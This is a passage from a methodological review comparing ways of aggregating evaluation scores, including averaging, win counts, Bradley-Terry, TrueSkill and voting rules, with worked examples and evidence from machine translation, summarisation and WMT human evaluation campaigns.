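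Limiting the weight of each item also makes a ranking harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put the model first on a leaderboard. For 22 language models tested on exam questions in 57 subjects, the median model needed 16 subjects if the leaderboard averaged scores and 44.5 if it averaged win rates. The calculation assumes that training on a subject puts the model first in it. Averaging scores lets a large gain in one subject make up for small deficits in many others, while a win rate increases only by the extra wins in that subject.

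### Ties and margins

The rule about the median needs an adjustment when there are ties, which Peyrard and colleagues ignore in their proof. If a system has 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, the median difference is zero, yet its win rate without ties is 40/70, or about 0.57. Expected Wins drops the ties, so its ranking of two systems follows the median of the remaining differences.

With three or more systems, dropping ties can reverse the order even when every answer is either right or wrong. In an invented test of 100 questions, system K answers 30 correctly. L answers the same 30 and 10 more. M answers 10 of K's 30 and another 50 that neither K nor L answers correctly.

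| System | Correct answers | Win rates against the other two | Expected Wins | With ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60 | 0.625 (L), 0.714 (K) | 0.670 | 0.625 |
| L | 40 | 0.375 (M), 1.000 (K) | 0.688 | 0.475 |
| K | 30 | 0.286 (M), 0.000 (L) | 0.143 | 0.400 |

M has the most correct answers and beats both rivals head to head, but Expected Wins ranks L first. L's perfect win rate against K comes from only ten questions, because the other ninety were ties, which are left out. Counting each tie as half a win would rank the systems by correct answers. This is true for any right-or-wrong scores when all systems answer the same questions, because a system's win rate against an opponent is then one half plus half the difference between their shares of correct answers.

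Researchers who convert scores into wins also have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. In the A, B, C example, this decision determines the ranking.

| Differences that count as ties | B against A | B against C | A against C | Order by Expected Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | 4–1 | B, A, C |
| 3 points or less | 0–1 | 3–1 | 3–1 | A, B, C |
| 10 points or less | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–0 | A, C, B |

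With a wider margin, only large wins count, which brings the ranking closer to the order of the averages. At ten points the two orders match, but a single sentence then decides all three comparisons.

Some margin is sensible, because judges who have to pick a winner will pick one even when they see almost no difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two language models as judges of paired answers. When they scored the answers on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, with no significant overall difference for either judge. When they had to choose, they still picked winners, but on many questions with almost equal scores their choices changed between repetitions.

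The margin can be based on the judge's consistency instead of a number of points. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a language model scores two chatbot answers on six criteria, once in each order of presentation. The comparison counts as a tie if the higher-scoring answer changes with the order, so even a large gap can become a tie.

### Cycles

Counting wins can also produce cycles, like those that Lopez found in the translation contests. Suppose three systems, F, G and H, have these scores on three sentences:

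| System | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

F beats G on sentences 1 and 3, G beats H on 1 and 2, and H beats F on 2 and 3, so the pairwise results form a cycle in which each system beats the next by two to one. Averages cannot form a cycle because each system has a single average, and numbers can always be ordered. A pairwise cycle can also occur when the averages are unequal. If H's last score were 9 instead of 3, H would have the highest average by two points but still lose to G on two of the three sentences.

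Expected Wins and the Bradley-Terry model also give each system one number, so they always return a ranking. Here they rate all three systems equally.

Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found them among language models by treating three metrics as the voters. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found a cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. Such metrics tend to conflict, since an accurate model is often slow, so they are more likely to produce cycles than judges who assess sentences for the same quality.

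Cycles cannot occur if the rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the models can be lined up, for example from small to large, so that each voter has one favourite point on the line and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. The middle one of any three models is then never a voter's last choice. In the F, G, H example, each system comes last on one sentence, so none of them can be in the middle. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of these, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

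### Dependence on who is entered

In the example above, F would rank above G without H, because F beat G by two to one. With H included, they are level. Peyrard and colleagues describe the same effect for Bradley-Terry. They looked for real cases of it in their own data and found none in test sets of more than ten items.

The effect can also reverse an order. In the earlier example, X beat Y 55 per cent of the time, but Expected Wins ranked Y first because Y won so often against Z. Removing Z puts X ahead by 0.55 to 0.45, even though preferences between X and Y have not changed. The raw averages of X and Y would normally stay the same.

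*Beyond Arrow* ranked 15 language models on a world history test by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which is equivalent to a Borda count. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude-3-Opus down a place for speed but not GPT-3.5. The paper reports such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects, many more than the search by Peyrard and colleagues would suggest. One likely reason is that only three ranks were averaged for each model, so a single changed rank could matter.

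*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with two algorithms. The first has an accuracy of 50 per cent on ten data sets and 80 per cent on ten others, and the second has the reverse, so both average 65 per cent and each wins ten times. When three more algorithms are added to the comparison, the first algorithm's Expected Wins score becomes 0.25 and the second's becomes 0.625, because two of the added algorithms always beat the first but beat the second only half the time. A common significance test based on average ranks then finds a significant difference between the original two, although their average accuracies and wins against each other are equal.

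Researchers can raise a new algorithm's Expected Wins score by also entering weaker versions of it, a case Benavoli and colleagues consider. Suppose the new algorithm and an existing rival each beat the other half the time. Two weaker versions always lose to the new algorithm, but they beat the rival whenever the new algorithm does. Adding them raises the new algorithm's score from 0.5 to 0.83, while the rival's stays at 0.5. For deciding between two particular algorithms, Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only those two algorithms' results, such as the sign test, which compares how often each beats the other.

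*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that clones of existing entrants can affect Elo ratings but don't change the winner under the voting rule Ranked Pairs. Ranked Pairs accepts the head-to-head results one by one, starting with the most decisive, and skips any result that would complete a cycle.

Averages have a similar weakness in that they depend on the choice of items. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes three systems that average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a fourth task that is almost a copy of the third reverses their order, with averages of 84, 85 and 88. The extra task affects win counts less strongly, producing ties instead of a reversal. Over three tasks, each system beats those ranked below it by two tasks to one, and over four tasks every pair is tied at two each.

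### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions at once. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to machine learning by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. If every task ranks one model above another, the final ranking should too. No single task should dictate the result. The order of two models should depend only on how the tasks rank those two. The method should also return a consistent ranking whatever rankings the tasks produce. Simple head-to-head majorities fail the last condition because they can form cycles, and Expected Wins fails the third because other models can affect the order of two models.

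The theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) cites a 1976 proof by Ralph Keeney that averaging satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when the voters give numerical ratings. But the ratings must be comparable across voters, and mixed scales break that assumption. Zhang and Hardt warn that a task with a much wider scale than the others can in effect determine the average. In the A, B, C example, marking the fifth sentence out of 10 had the opposite effect, giving that sentence too little weight to keep A ahead of B.

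## How often does the choice of aggregation change the ranking?

Averaging scores and counting wins put most pairs of systems in the same order, but they often rank different systems first. The studies that show this keep every score fixed and change only the aggregation, so new judges or outputs cannot explain a change in the ranking.

### The largest comparison

Peyrard and colleagues collected automatic metric scores for real systems in summarisation, translation, image captioning and dialogue. They treated each combination of a data set and a metric as one evaluation set-up, which gave 296 set-ups across 18 metrics and 73,471 pairs of systems. They ranked the systems in each set-up by mean, median and the Bradley-Terry model, and repeated the comparison with TrueSkill and Elo.

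| Procedures compared | Pairs in a different order | Different best system | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley-Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley-Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |
| Mean and TrueSkill | 18% | 44% | 76% |
| Mean and Elo | 20% | 55% | 84% |
| Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill | 18% | 53% | 72% |
| Bradley-Terry and Elo | 16% | 38% | 75% |
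| Elo and TrueSkill | 18% | 45% | 71% |

The last column ignores the order within the top three and counts only set-ups where a different system got in.

According to the paper's abstract, the choice of aggregation method changes the best system in about 30 per cent of set-ups, but the table gives 40 per cent for the mean versus Bradley-Terry. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may come from averaging the three comparisons among mean, median and Bradley-Terry, which gives 33 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is the relevant one for choosing between averaging and counting wins.

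The 296 set-ups are not independent, because they reuse just over twenty data sets, most of them scored with 11 or 13 metrics, and several of the metrics are close variants of each other. Three summarisation contests, with 50 to 58 systems but fewer than 50 items each, supply about 77 per cent of the pairs. Translation contests supply at least two thirds of the set-ups, so the 40 per cent figure mostly describes translation.

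Much of the disagreement in the TrueSkill and Elo rows probably comes from the algorithms themselves, so these rows are weaker evidence against averaging than they appear. TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry both use only who won each item, yet they order 18 per cent of pairs differently, as often as TrueSkill disagrees with the mean. Peyrard and colleagues ran TrueSkill and Elo with default settings, which make late matches affect the ratings more than early ones. Methods that fit all the comparisons at once can agree much better. In *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build interactive dashboards, the Bradley-Terry model, a Thurstone model and plain average win rates all ranked eight models in the same order.

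### Test size, task and metric

Peyrard and colleagues tested whether more data would remove the disagreement by drawing samples of 10 to 5,000 items. The procedures agreed more as the samples grew, but the mean and Bradley-Terry still ordered about 10 per cent of pairs differently on large samples. This suggests that noise is not the only cause, since disagreement due to noise alone would keep shrinking.

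The disagreement also depends on the task. Across the main metrics, the mean and Bradley-Terry ordered 3 to 12 per cent of pairs of systems differently in translation, 4 to 14 per cent in summarisation, 18 to 20 per cent in captioning and 12 to 28 per cent in dialogue. The dialogue figures are the least reliable, because those data sets have only 60 items and four or five systems. With four systems there are only six pairs, so one pair ordered differently amounts to 17 per cent. The captioning data, by contrast, have twelve systems and 40,504 items.

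The aggregation methods disagreed most on scores from variants of BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference. They disagreed less on scores from BERTScore and MoverScore, which use a language model to compare meanings. In the 2018 translation contests, the mean and Bradley-Terry picked different best systems 67 per cent of the time under BLEU and 43 per cent under BERTScore. In 2017, the figures were 17 and 15 per cent. One possible reason for the greater disagreement under BLEU is that a sentence's score can be near zero when the translation shares no long word sequence with the reference and jump when it shares one, so a few sentences could produce very large gaps. Researchers usually calculate BLEU from counts pooled over the whole test set, so the average of sentence scores tested here is not the figure that most translation papers publish.

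Peyrard and colleagues simulated mixed item types as well as the outliers described earlier. They made some items easier by adding the same amount to every system's expected score. This made the median's ranking less accurate but should not affect the mean's, because the added amount cancels out when comparing averages. They infer from the real data that disagreement between the median and Bradley-Terry indicates mixed item types, and that disagreement between the mean and the median indicates outliers. The inference about outliers is loose, because skewed scores can also make the mean and median disagree when none of the scores are faulty.

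### Why a few swapped pairs can change the winner

The same number of reordered pairs can affect a ranking in different ways. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so 9 per cent is about six pairs. If those are first and second, third and fourth, and so on down the ranking, every system changes place and there is a new winner. Six reordered pairs could also reverse the last four systems and leave the top eight unchanged.

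Changing the aggregation method mostly swaps systems with similar scores, and leading systems are often close. In the data Colombo and colleagues collected for GLUE, a benchmark of nine English-language tasks, the top seven systems have average scores between 87.5 and 88.6. Peyrard and colleagues' results on other data sets show how much the gap at the top matters. The mean and Bradley-Terry ordered 6 to 8 per cent of pairs differently in the 2009 summarisation contest but always picked the same best system, whereas in captioning with BLEU they never agreed on the best system.

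The choice of aggregation does not change the winner when one model clearly leads. *fev-bench* ranks forecasting models on 100 tasks, both by win rate and by average reduction in error relative to a simple baseline. Its main results for forecasts that give a range of outcomes include 12 models. The two rankings differ on only four of the 66 pairs, and Chronos-2 is first in both, with a win rate of 91.4 per cent against 83.3 per cent for the next model. For forecasts of a single value, the rankings differ on five pairs, and Chronos-2 again comes first.

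The swaps in *fev-bench* also show that a win rate ignores the size of each win. In both sets of results, TabPFN-TS ranks sixth by win rate but fourth by average error reduction. It can use extra information in some tasks, such as known future values of a related quantity, which most of the other pretrained models ignore. Large gains on those tasks raise its average more than its number of wins. The benchmark averages errors as ratios, which limits the effect of extreme results, so a plain average might have differed more from the win rates.

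The choice of test items can also change the winner, so a new winner under a different aggregation method does not necessarily show that aggregation matters more than other choices. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) re-ranked the entrants in 56 contests on outlining structures, such as organs, in medical images. When they resampled the test images, the original winner stayed first in every sample in only 21 per cent of the contests, even under the most common metric. Leaving out one test image put another team first in up to 16 per cent of cases. Medical image contests typically had about 20 test images, far fewer than the number of sentences in a translation contest.

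For most pairs of systems in the data that Peyrard and colleagues used, the order is not certain under either procedure. The difference was significant for 41 per cent of pairs under a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference could be due to chance, and for 35 per cent under a sign test, which uses only wins and losses. When the difference between two systems is not significant under either test, the two procedures can rank them in opposite orders without contradicting each other. Peyrard and colleagues did not report how many of the swapped pairs had significant differences in opposite directions, which would have shown how many of the disagreements are real.

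### Finding errors in translations

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) used Bradley-Terry to re-rank the entrants in the 2021 Eval4NLP contest for four language pairs. Entrants had to explain a translation's quality score by showing which words in the source sentence and the translation were responsible. The organisers had compared these explanations with errors marked by people, using three measures, and ranked the entrants by their averages.

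The two procedures ordered between 0 and 38 per cent of the pairs of entrants differently, depending on the measure and the language pair. The average disagreement was about 5 per cent for the two measures that use the whole ranking of suspect words, and about 21 per cent for the third, which counts only how many of the marked errors are among an entrant's top few words. Leiter and colleagues think this sensitivity could make the third measure unreliable. Ties may explain some of the sensitivity. When a sentence has only one marked error, each entrant scores either 0 or 1 on the third measure, so many entrants tie, and Bradley-Terry as Peyrard and colleagues used it counts only wins.

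For German–Chinese, Leiter and colleagues found one case where averaging probably chose the wrong winner and one where Bradley-Terry may have done so, both using the third measure. On the source sentences, Kyoto-1 had the best average but was significantly better than only three of nine entrants. Bradley-Terry chose Unbabel-18, which won eight of nine comparisons. On the translations, Kyoto-1 again had the best average, and it would also have won under simple head-to-head majorities. It beat nine of ten entrants, including Unbabel-18, but mostly by narrow margins. Bradley-Terry put it fifth and Unbabel-18 first because Unbabel-18 won more comparisons in total, which is a real-data example of the Borda count's weakness.

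### Combining several tasks

Benchmarks such as GLUE usually average a system's scores over several tasks. Colombo and colleagues replaced the average with a Borda count over the tasks. They compared the two rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.92 for the 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 systems on its harder successor SuperGLUE, and 0.82 for 15 systems on the multilingual benchmark XTREME. About 4, 5 and 9 per cent of system pairs, respectively, therefore changed order.

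The best system stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but on XTREME, PolyGlot fell from third place by average to sixth by Borda count. Its average, 80.6, matched the next system's to one decimal place. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) also found that the Borda count gives results similar to averaging for the top four places on GLUE and the top six on SuperGLUE. Other voting rules changed the rankings more, and some put the human baseline back in a leading position.

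Colombo and colleagues found far more disagreement when they started from scores for single items. On nine data sets, each with several metrics, they compared three procedures: averaging the scores, adding up the ranks over all items and metrics at once, and adding up the ranks within each metric and then across metrics (a two-step Borda count). On eight of the nine data sets, each procedure chose a different winner. Tau between the average and the two-step Borda count ranged from 0.01 to 0.52, so between 24 and 50 per cent of pairs changed order.

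These figures are weak evidence about averaging. The two Borda counts add up ranks from the same scores, but tau between them ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, so their rankings were almost unrelated. Adding the ranks in one step rather than two seems too small a difference to explain this, and the cause may be a problem in the data or the calculation. The metrics also use different scales, which distorts any plain average over them.

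Colombo and colleagues also removed tasks or metrics at random and found that the Borda rankings changed less than the averages did. But when Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled test images under a single metric, rankings by average score were more stable than rankings that first ranked the teams on each image. These results are compatible because removing a metric with an unusually wide scale can change an average a lot, while within one metric the scale stays the same and turning scores into ranks only discards information.

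### Ten systems with almost no change

The ranking in *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), a contest on outlining lymph nodes in chest scans, stayed stable across four combinations of mean or median with ranking before or after aggregation. In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) scored ten published systems with three metrics that need no human correction to compare against. SOME imitates human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning. Scribendi gives a sentence +1, 0 or −1, mainly according to whether a language model finds the corrected version more probable than the original. IMPARA estimates the quality of the corrected sentence. They averaged the sentence scores, summed them, or turned them into wins and losses for TrueSkill.

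Each cell in the table gives a system's rank by average or total score, followed by its rank by TrueSkill. An equals sign marks a tie in the published figures.

| System | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| UL2-20B | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Chat-LLaMa-2-13B-FT | 3=, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Chat-LLaMa-2-7B-FT | 3=, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| ENS-GRECO | 5, 5 | 5, 5= | 5, 5 |
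| CTC-Copy | 6, 6= | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |
| ENS-ENS | 7, 6= | 6, 5= | 7, 7 |
| ENS-Voting | 8, 8 | 7, 7 | 8, 8 |
| GECToR-2024 | 9, 9 | 9=, 9 | 10, 9 |
| EditScorer | 10, 10 | 9=, 10 | 9, 10 |

Apart from ties, only one of the 135 comparisons (45 pairs under each of three metrics) changes order. It is between the last two systems under IMPARA, whose average scores are 0.707 and 0.706.

The scores probably explain part of this agreement. A Scribendi score has only three possible values, so the score on one sentence cannot outweigh the scores on many others. Large gaps between SOME or IMPARA scores may be rare because different corrections of the same sentence usually share most of their words. TrueSkill's settings may matter too. The published means are close to zero, so Goto and colleagues may have used the settings for translation contests, under which match order has little effect, rather than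 the defaults that Peyrard and colleagues used.

The choice of metric changed the ranking of these ten systems much more than the choice of aggregation did. Chat-LLaMa-2-7B-FT is first under Scribendi and fourth under IMPARA, whichever way the scores are combined.

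## Do people rank systems alike when they compare and when they score?

Mostly they do. In two machine translation evaluations, people judged the same systems both by comparing and by scoring, and each time the two methods put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Unlike studies that re-aggregate a fixed set of scores, these evaluations also changed the judges' task, and one of them also changed the judges.

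### WMT's double evaluation in 2016

In 2016 WMT ranked the systems in seven translation directions twice. For the official ranking, researchers from 33 groups ranked up to five translations at a time, and the organisers ran TrueSkill on the results. For the trial of direct assessment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored one translation at a time for adequacy, seeing the reference translation but not the source sentence. The organisers then averaged the standardised scores.

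Bojar and colleagues reported correlations of 0.920 to 0.997 between the TrueSkill values and the average scores. The table also shows how many pairs of systems changed order between the two, counted from the published values, and how many of those pairs were in different rank clusters in the official ranking.

| Direction | Systems | Correlation | Pairs in a different order | Of these, in different clusters | Same system first |
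|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 6 | 0.997 | 1 of 15 | 1 | yes |
| Finnish–English | 9 | 0.996 | 3 of 36 | 0 | no |
| Turkish–English | 9 | 0.988 | 1 of 36 | 0 | yes |
| English–Russian | 12 | 0.975 | 8 of 66 | 2 | yes |
| German–English | 10 | 0.964 | 2 of 45 | 1 | yes |
| Russian–English | 10 | 0.961 | 6 of 45 | 3 | no |
| Romanian–English | 7 | 0.920 | 1 of 21 | 0 | yes |

In total, 22 of 264 pairs (8 per cent) changed order. In 15 of the 22, both systems were in the same cluster, so they were already tied in the official ranking. The winner changed in two directions, and both times the old and new winners were in the top cluster.

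The correlations are a poor measure of how well the rankings agree. Romanian–English has the lowest correlation but only one reversed pair, because the correlation also depends on the distances between systems. TrueSkill scored UEDIN-NMT well above UEDIN-PBMT (0.38 against 0.10), while direct assessment scored them almost equally (0.044 against 0.025). A single very weak system can also raise the correlation. In Russian–English, both methods put ONLINE-F far behind the rest, and without it the correlation falls from 0.96 to about 0.78.

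The seven reversals between clusters are harder to dismiss as noise. Three of them involve the same Russian–English system, a rule-based program from the company PROMT, which was ninth of ten in the official ranking but fifth for adequacy. For translations into English, the workers on Mechanical Turk also scored fluency, this time without a reference, and PROMT's program was ninth for fluency too. In all five reversals between clusters for translation into English, the fluency scores put the two systems in the same order as the official ranking. The other two reversals were in English–Russian, which had no fluency scores.

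This suggests that some of the disagreement came from the criterion rather than from the choice between comparing and scoring. The researchers ranked translations by overall quality, so they could mark down an accurate but awkward sentence, while adequacy covers only meaning. They don't seem to have ranked by fluency alone, because in German–English the fluency scores reverse eight pairs and the adequacy scores only two.

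In the 2016 trial, the judges were researchers in one method and paid workers in the other, and only the researchers saw the source sentence. The five-way task also left out sentences longer than 30 words, while direct assessment had no such limit. The rankings were similar despite these differences, which is good evidence that the large gaps between systems were real. But any of the differences could have caused the reversals.

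### Why WMT switched to scores

In the conference talk *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) gave reasons for considering direct assessment alone in 2017, including its high correlation with the official ranking and the time it would save. WMT asked participants for 100 sets of three rankings per submitted system, which takes roughly eight hours at about five minutes per set. Graham estimated that direct assessment might need 500 translations per system, which takes about two and a half hours at half an hour per hundred.

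The estimated saving comes from reading 500 translations instead of 1,500, so it depends on 500 being enough, and Graham noted that some contests might need more. Judges take about 20 seconds per translation when ranking, since a set of three rankings contains up to 15 translations, and 18 seconds under direct assessment. The trial itself used an average of 2,666 adequacy scores per system, which would take about 13 hours at 18 seconds each. The organisers also discarded slightly more scores than they kept because the workers had failed the quality check.

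Direct assessment found almost as many significant differences between systems as the five-way rankings did. Graham considered this comparison unfair to direct assessment, because WMT had copied each ranking judgment to every system that produced the same sentence but had not copied the scores.

Judges who score against a reference also don't need to know the source language, so crowd workers could judge all translations into English. Researchers would then have to judge only the directions for which WMT could not find enough workers. In the trial, those were all the directions out of English except English–Russian. WMT made direct assessment its standard method in 2017.

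### The same translators, three tasks

Song and colleagues removed one of the main weaknesses of the 2016 trial by using the same judges throughout. Belz and Kow had compared rating scales with preference judgements in 2010, and Song and colleagues cite them for the point that the task itself can affect how judges behave. They had professional translators assess news translations from the 2023 WMT contest in three ways:

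- **Single error annotation.** The translator sees one translation, marks each error, and classifies it by type and severity. The errors determine the score.
- **Side-by-side error annotation.** The translator does the same with two translations on the screen.
- **Side-by-side preference.** The translator only picks the better of the two or calls them equal.

The same three translators assessed each translation in all three ways. Song and colleagues used five pairs of systems for Chinese–English and five for English–German. They chose systems that an automatic metric rated as similar in quality, which made the test harder than ranking a typical set of systems.

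| | Single error annotation | Side-by-side error annotation | Side-by-side preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the translators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement was higher when translators compared translations, but simply choosing the better one barely improved on annotating each translation separately. The only large gain came from marking errors side by side in English–German. Agreement was low under every method, so translators often disagreed about individual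 segments.

Single annotation is noisy partly because translators treat the same mistake differently from one translation to the next. When both translations of a Chinese–English segment contained the same error, translators marked it consistently in only 27 per cent of cases if they saw the translations separately, but in about 68 per cent if they saw them side by side. In English–German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 per cent. An error that both systems made could therefore count against only one of them, which probably explains some of the differences that single annotation finds between equally good translations.

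In nine of the ten pairs, the same system came out ahead in the preference judgements and in both kinds of error annotation. The exception was ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y in English–German. ONLINE-A was significantly better in both kinds of error annotation, while ONLINE-Y was slightly but not significantly ahead in the preference judgements. Translators had called the two equal in 37 per cent of those judgements.

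Song and colleagues conclude that preference is a reliable and efficient way to rank systems, at about two thirds of the cost of single error annotation, but that its coarse scale makes subtle differences hard to detect. Their significance tests only partly support the claim about subtle differences. Preference judgments showed a significant difference in all five Chinese–English pairs, including one that neither kind of error annotation could separate. In English–German they did not separate two pairs, one of them ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y. Ten pairs are too few to say which method is more sensitive. The comparison is also weaker because the single annotations date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, when the translators had more experience.

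### Penalty points and missing opponents

Song and colleagues turned the preferences into average penalty points, without a rating algorithm. For two systems, this is little more than counting wins and losses, with "much better" counting double. The result therefore supports asking judges for preferences, but it doesn't show how well preferences rank a larger set of systems.

Ranking all ten Chinese–English systems by penalty points would be misleading because each system faced only one opponent. ONLINE-W met a weak one and received 0.29 penalty points on average, the fewest of the ten. GPT-4 met the other top system and received 0.47. Sorting by penalty points would put ONLINE-W first and GPT-4 sixth, whereas single error annotation puts GPT-4 second and ONLINE-W seventh.

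Expected Wins and TrueSkill were meant to address this problem of opponent strength. Neither could correct for it here, because no chain of comparisons connects one pair of Chinese–English systems to another. Error scores can be compared without such a chain. In English–German, GPT-4 appeared in two side-by-side pairs, and its standardised error score was almost the same against both opponents (−0.29 and −0.31, where lower is better).

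### Seeing translations together without choosing one

Judges can also score translations while comparing them. In 2018 Novikova, Dušek and Rieser proposed RankME, a method for evaluating generated text in which judges see several outputs side by side and score each one instead of ranking them. Zouhar and colleagues describe their own translation protocol as similar. Their judges always gave scores, and the researchers always averaged them, so any change in the ranking must come from what the judges saw on screen or from chance.

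Nine systems and a human translator translated the same English texts into Japanese. When judges saw three translations at a time instead of one, four of the 45 pairs changed order. Three of those pairs were among the human translation, Claude 4 and a translation model from Cohere. The human translation rose from fifth place to third because its average score went up by 5.8 points, while the other two gained 2.8 and 1.6. The fourth pair was two systems whose averages were within 1.5 points of each other in both set-ups. No pair changed order when judges saw four translations instead of three.

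Judges agreed with each other modestly more when they saw three translations on the screen than when they saw one. Two judges' scores for the same translation differed by 17.0 points on average with three on the screen and by 20.0 with one. But judges who scored the same translation twice were no more consistent with themselves. Their two scores differed by 10.5 points on average with three on the screen and by 9.7 with one.

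The ranking was also hardly more repeatable with three translations on the screen than with one. Zouhar and colleagues compared rankings from random portions of the data with the ranking from all of it, and Kendall's tau averaged 0.81 with three translations and 0.80 with one. There may have been little room for improvement, because each judge scored all the translations of a document even when they appeared one by one. This arrangement roughly doubled repeatability for English–German in simulations by Riley and colleagues.

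### What WMT uses now

WMT later moved away from direct assessment. Song and colleagues recount that direct assessment scores became unreliable as systems improved, and that by 2021 the method was ranking good human translations below machine output. Researchers responded by having professional translators annotate errors.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which judges marked translation errors in all 16 of the language directions that people evaluated. In 14 of them, judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the segment from 0 to 100. The organisers expected these scores to be more robust than direct assessment because judges chose them just after marking the errors. In the other two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, the score came from the errors alone, weighted by type and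 severity.

WMT ranked the 2025 systems by their plain average scores, without TrueSkill or any other rating algorithm, and used a paired significance test to form rank clusters. In the 14 directions with scores from 0 to 100, the organisers collected two scores for each segment. In the 12 of these with more than one judge, all the judges also completed one identical task, which let the organisers measure their agreement. The correlation between judges on this task ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Arabic. It was only 0.23 for English–Chinese, which had 39 judges.

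Human judges could not assess every entry, so automatic metrics first reduced the field to about 18 systems per direction. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the metrics in every direction but one, but the judges most often preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones, and to show judges several translations at once. Judges would still give scores. In its instructions for that year's metrics contest, WMT (2026) said that it would test metrics against "human-annotated contrastive ESA scores", the kind that Zouhar and colleagues, several of whom are also WMT organisers, developed. To make it feasible to judge every entry, the organisers planned to show weaker systems to judges less and less often as the campaign went on, as WMT (2026) told participants in another of its contests. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers'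 report, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", on the November conference programme.

The plan partly reverses WMT's 2016 decision to adopt direct assessment so that a translation's neighbours could not influence its score. WMT now shows the neighbours on purpose, because they help judges notice errors and save reading time. Sending judges to the stronger systems resembles TrueSkill's choice of close matches, but it makes plain averages harder to compare. The stronger systems would appear beside other strong ones more often, which lowered a translation's score by about half a point in the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues. Weaker systems would also have scores for fewer segments, so their averages would be comparable only if those segments were about as difficult as the rest.

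### The question and the arithmetic

How judges are asked to compare or score translations affects what they notice and what they value. Asking about adequacy alone moved PROMT's program up four places. Showing translations together made judges treat shared errors more consistently and raised the human translation above two systems. Allowing a tie led translators to call more pairs equal. No rating algorithm can undo these effects, because they are already in the judgements.

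The way scores are calculated determines how much each judgement counts. Averaging penalty points would put ONLINE-W first because the average does not account for the strength of its opponent, even though the translators' preference between the two systems was sensible.

The sizes of the two effects are harder to separate. Peyrard and colleagues changed only the arithmetic and found that averages and the Bradley-Terry model ordered 9 per cent of pairs differently. WMT's double evaluation changed the arithmetic, the question and the judges together, and only 8 per cent of pairs changed order. The smaller figure doesn't show that the question has no effect, because the first figure comes from automatic metrics and the second from people, and they cover different systems. Both kinds of change mostly reverse pairs that are already close, so their combined effect needn't equal the sum of the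 two.

The 2016 data could further separate these explanations. Wherever workers had scored two systems' translations of the same sentence, one could convert the scores into wins and losses and run TrueSkill on them. If the new ranking matched the official one better than the ranking by average score does, the way the rankings are calculated would explain part of the disagreement. If PROMT's program stayed in fifth place, the cause would have to be the question or the people who answered it.

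## Should an automatic metric be aggregated the way the human ranking was?

An automatic metric should be aggregated the way the human ranking was if the aim is to test how well the metric reproduces that ranking. Otherwise, a difference in aggregation can look like a fault in the metric. But a closer match doesn't show that the human ranking's aggregation method is the better way to measure quality.

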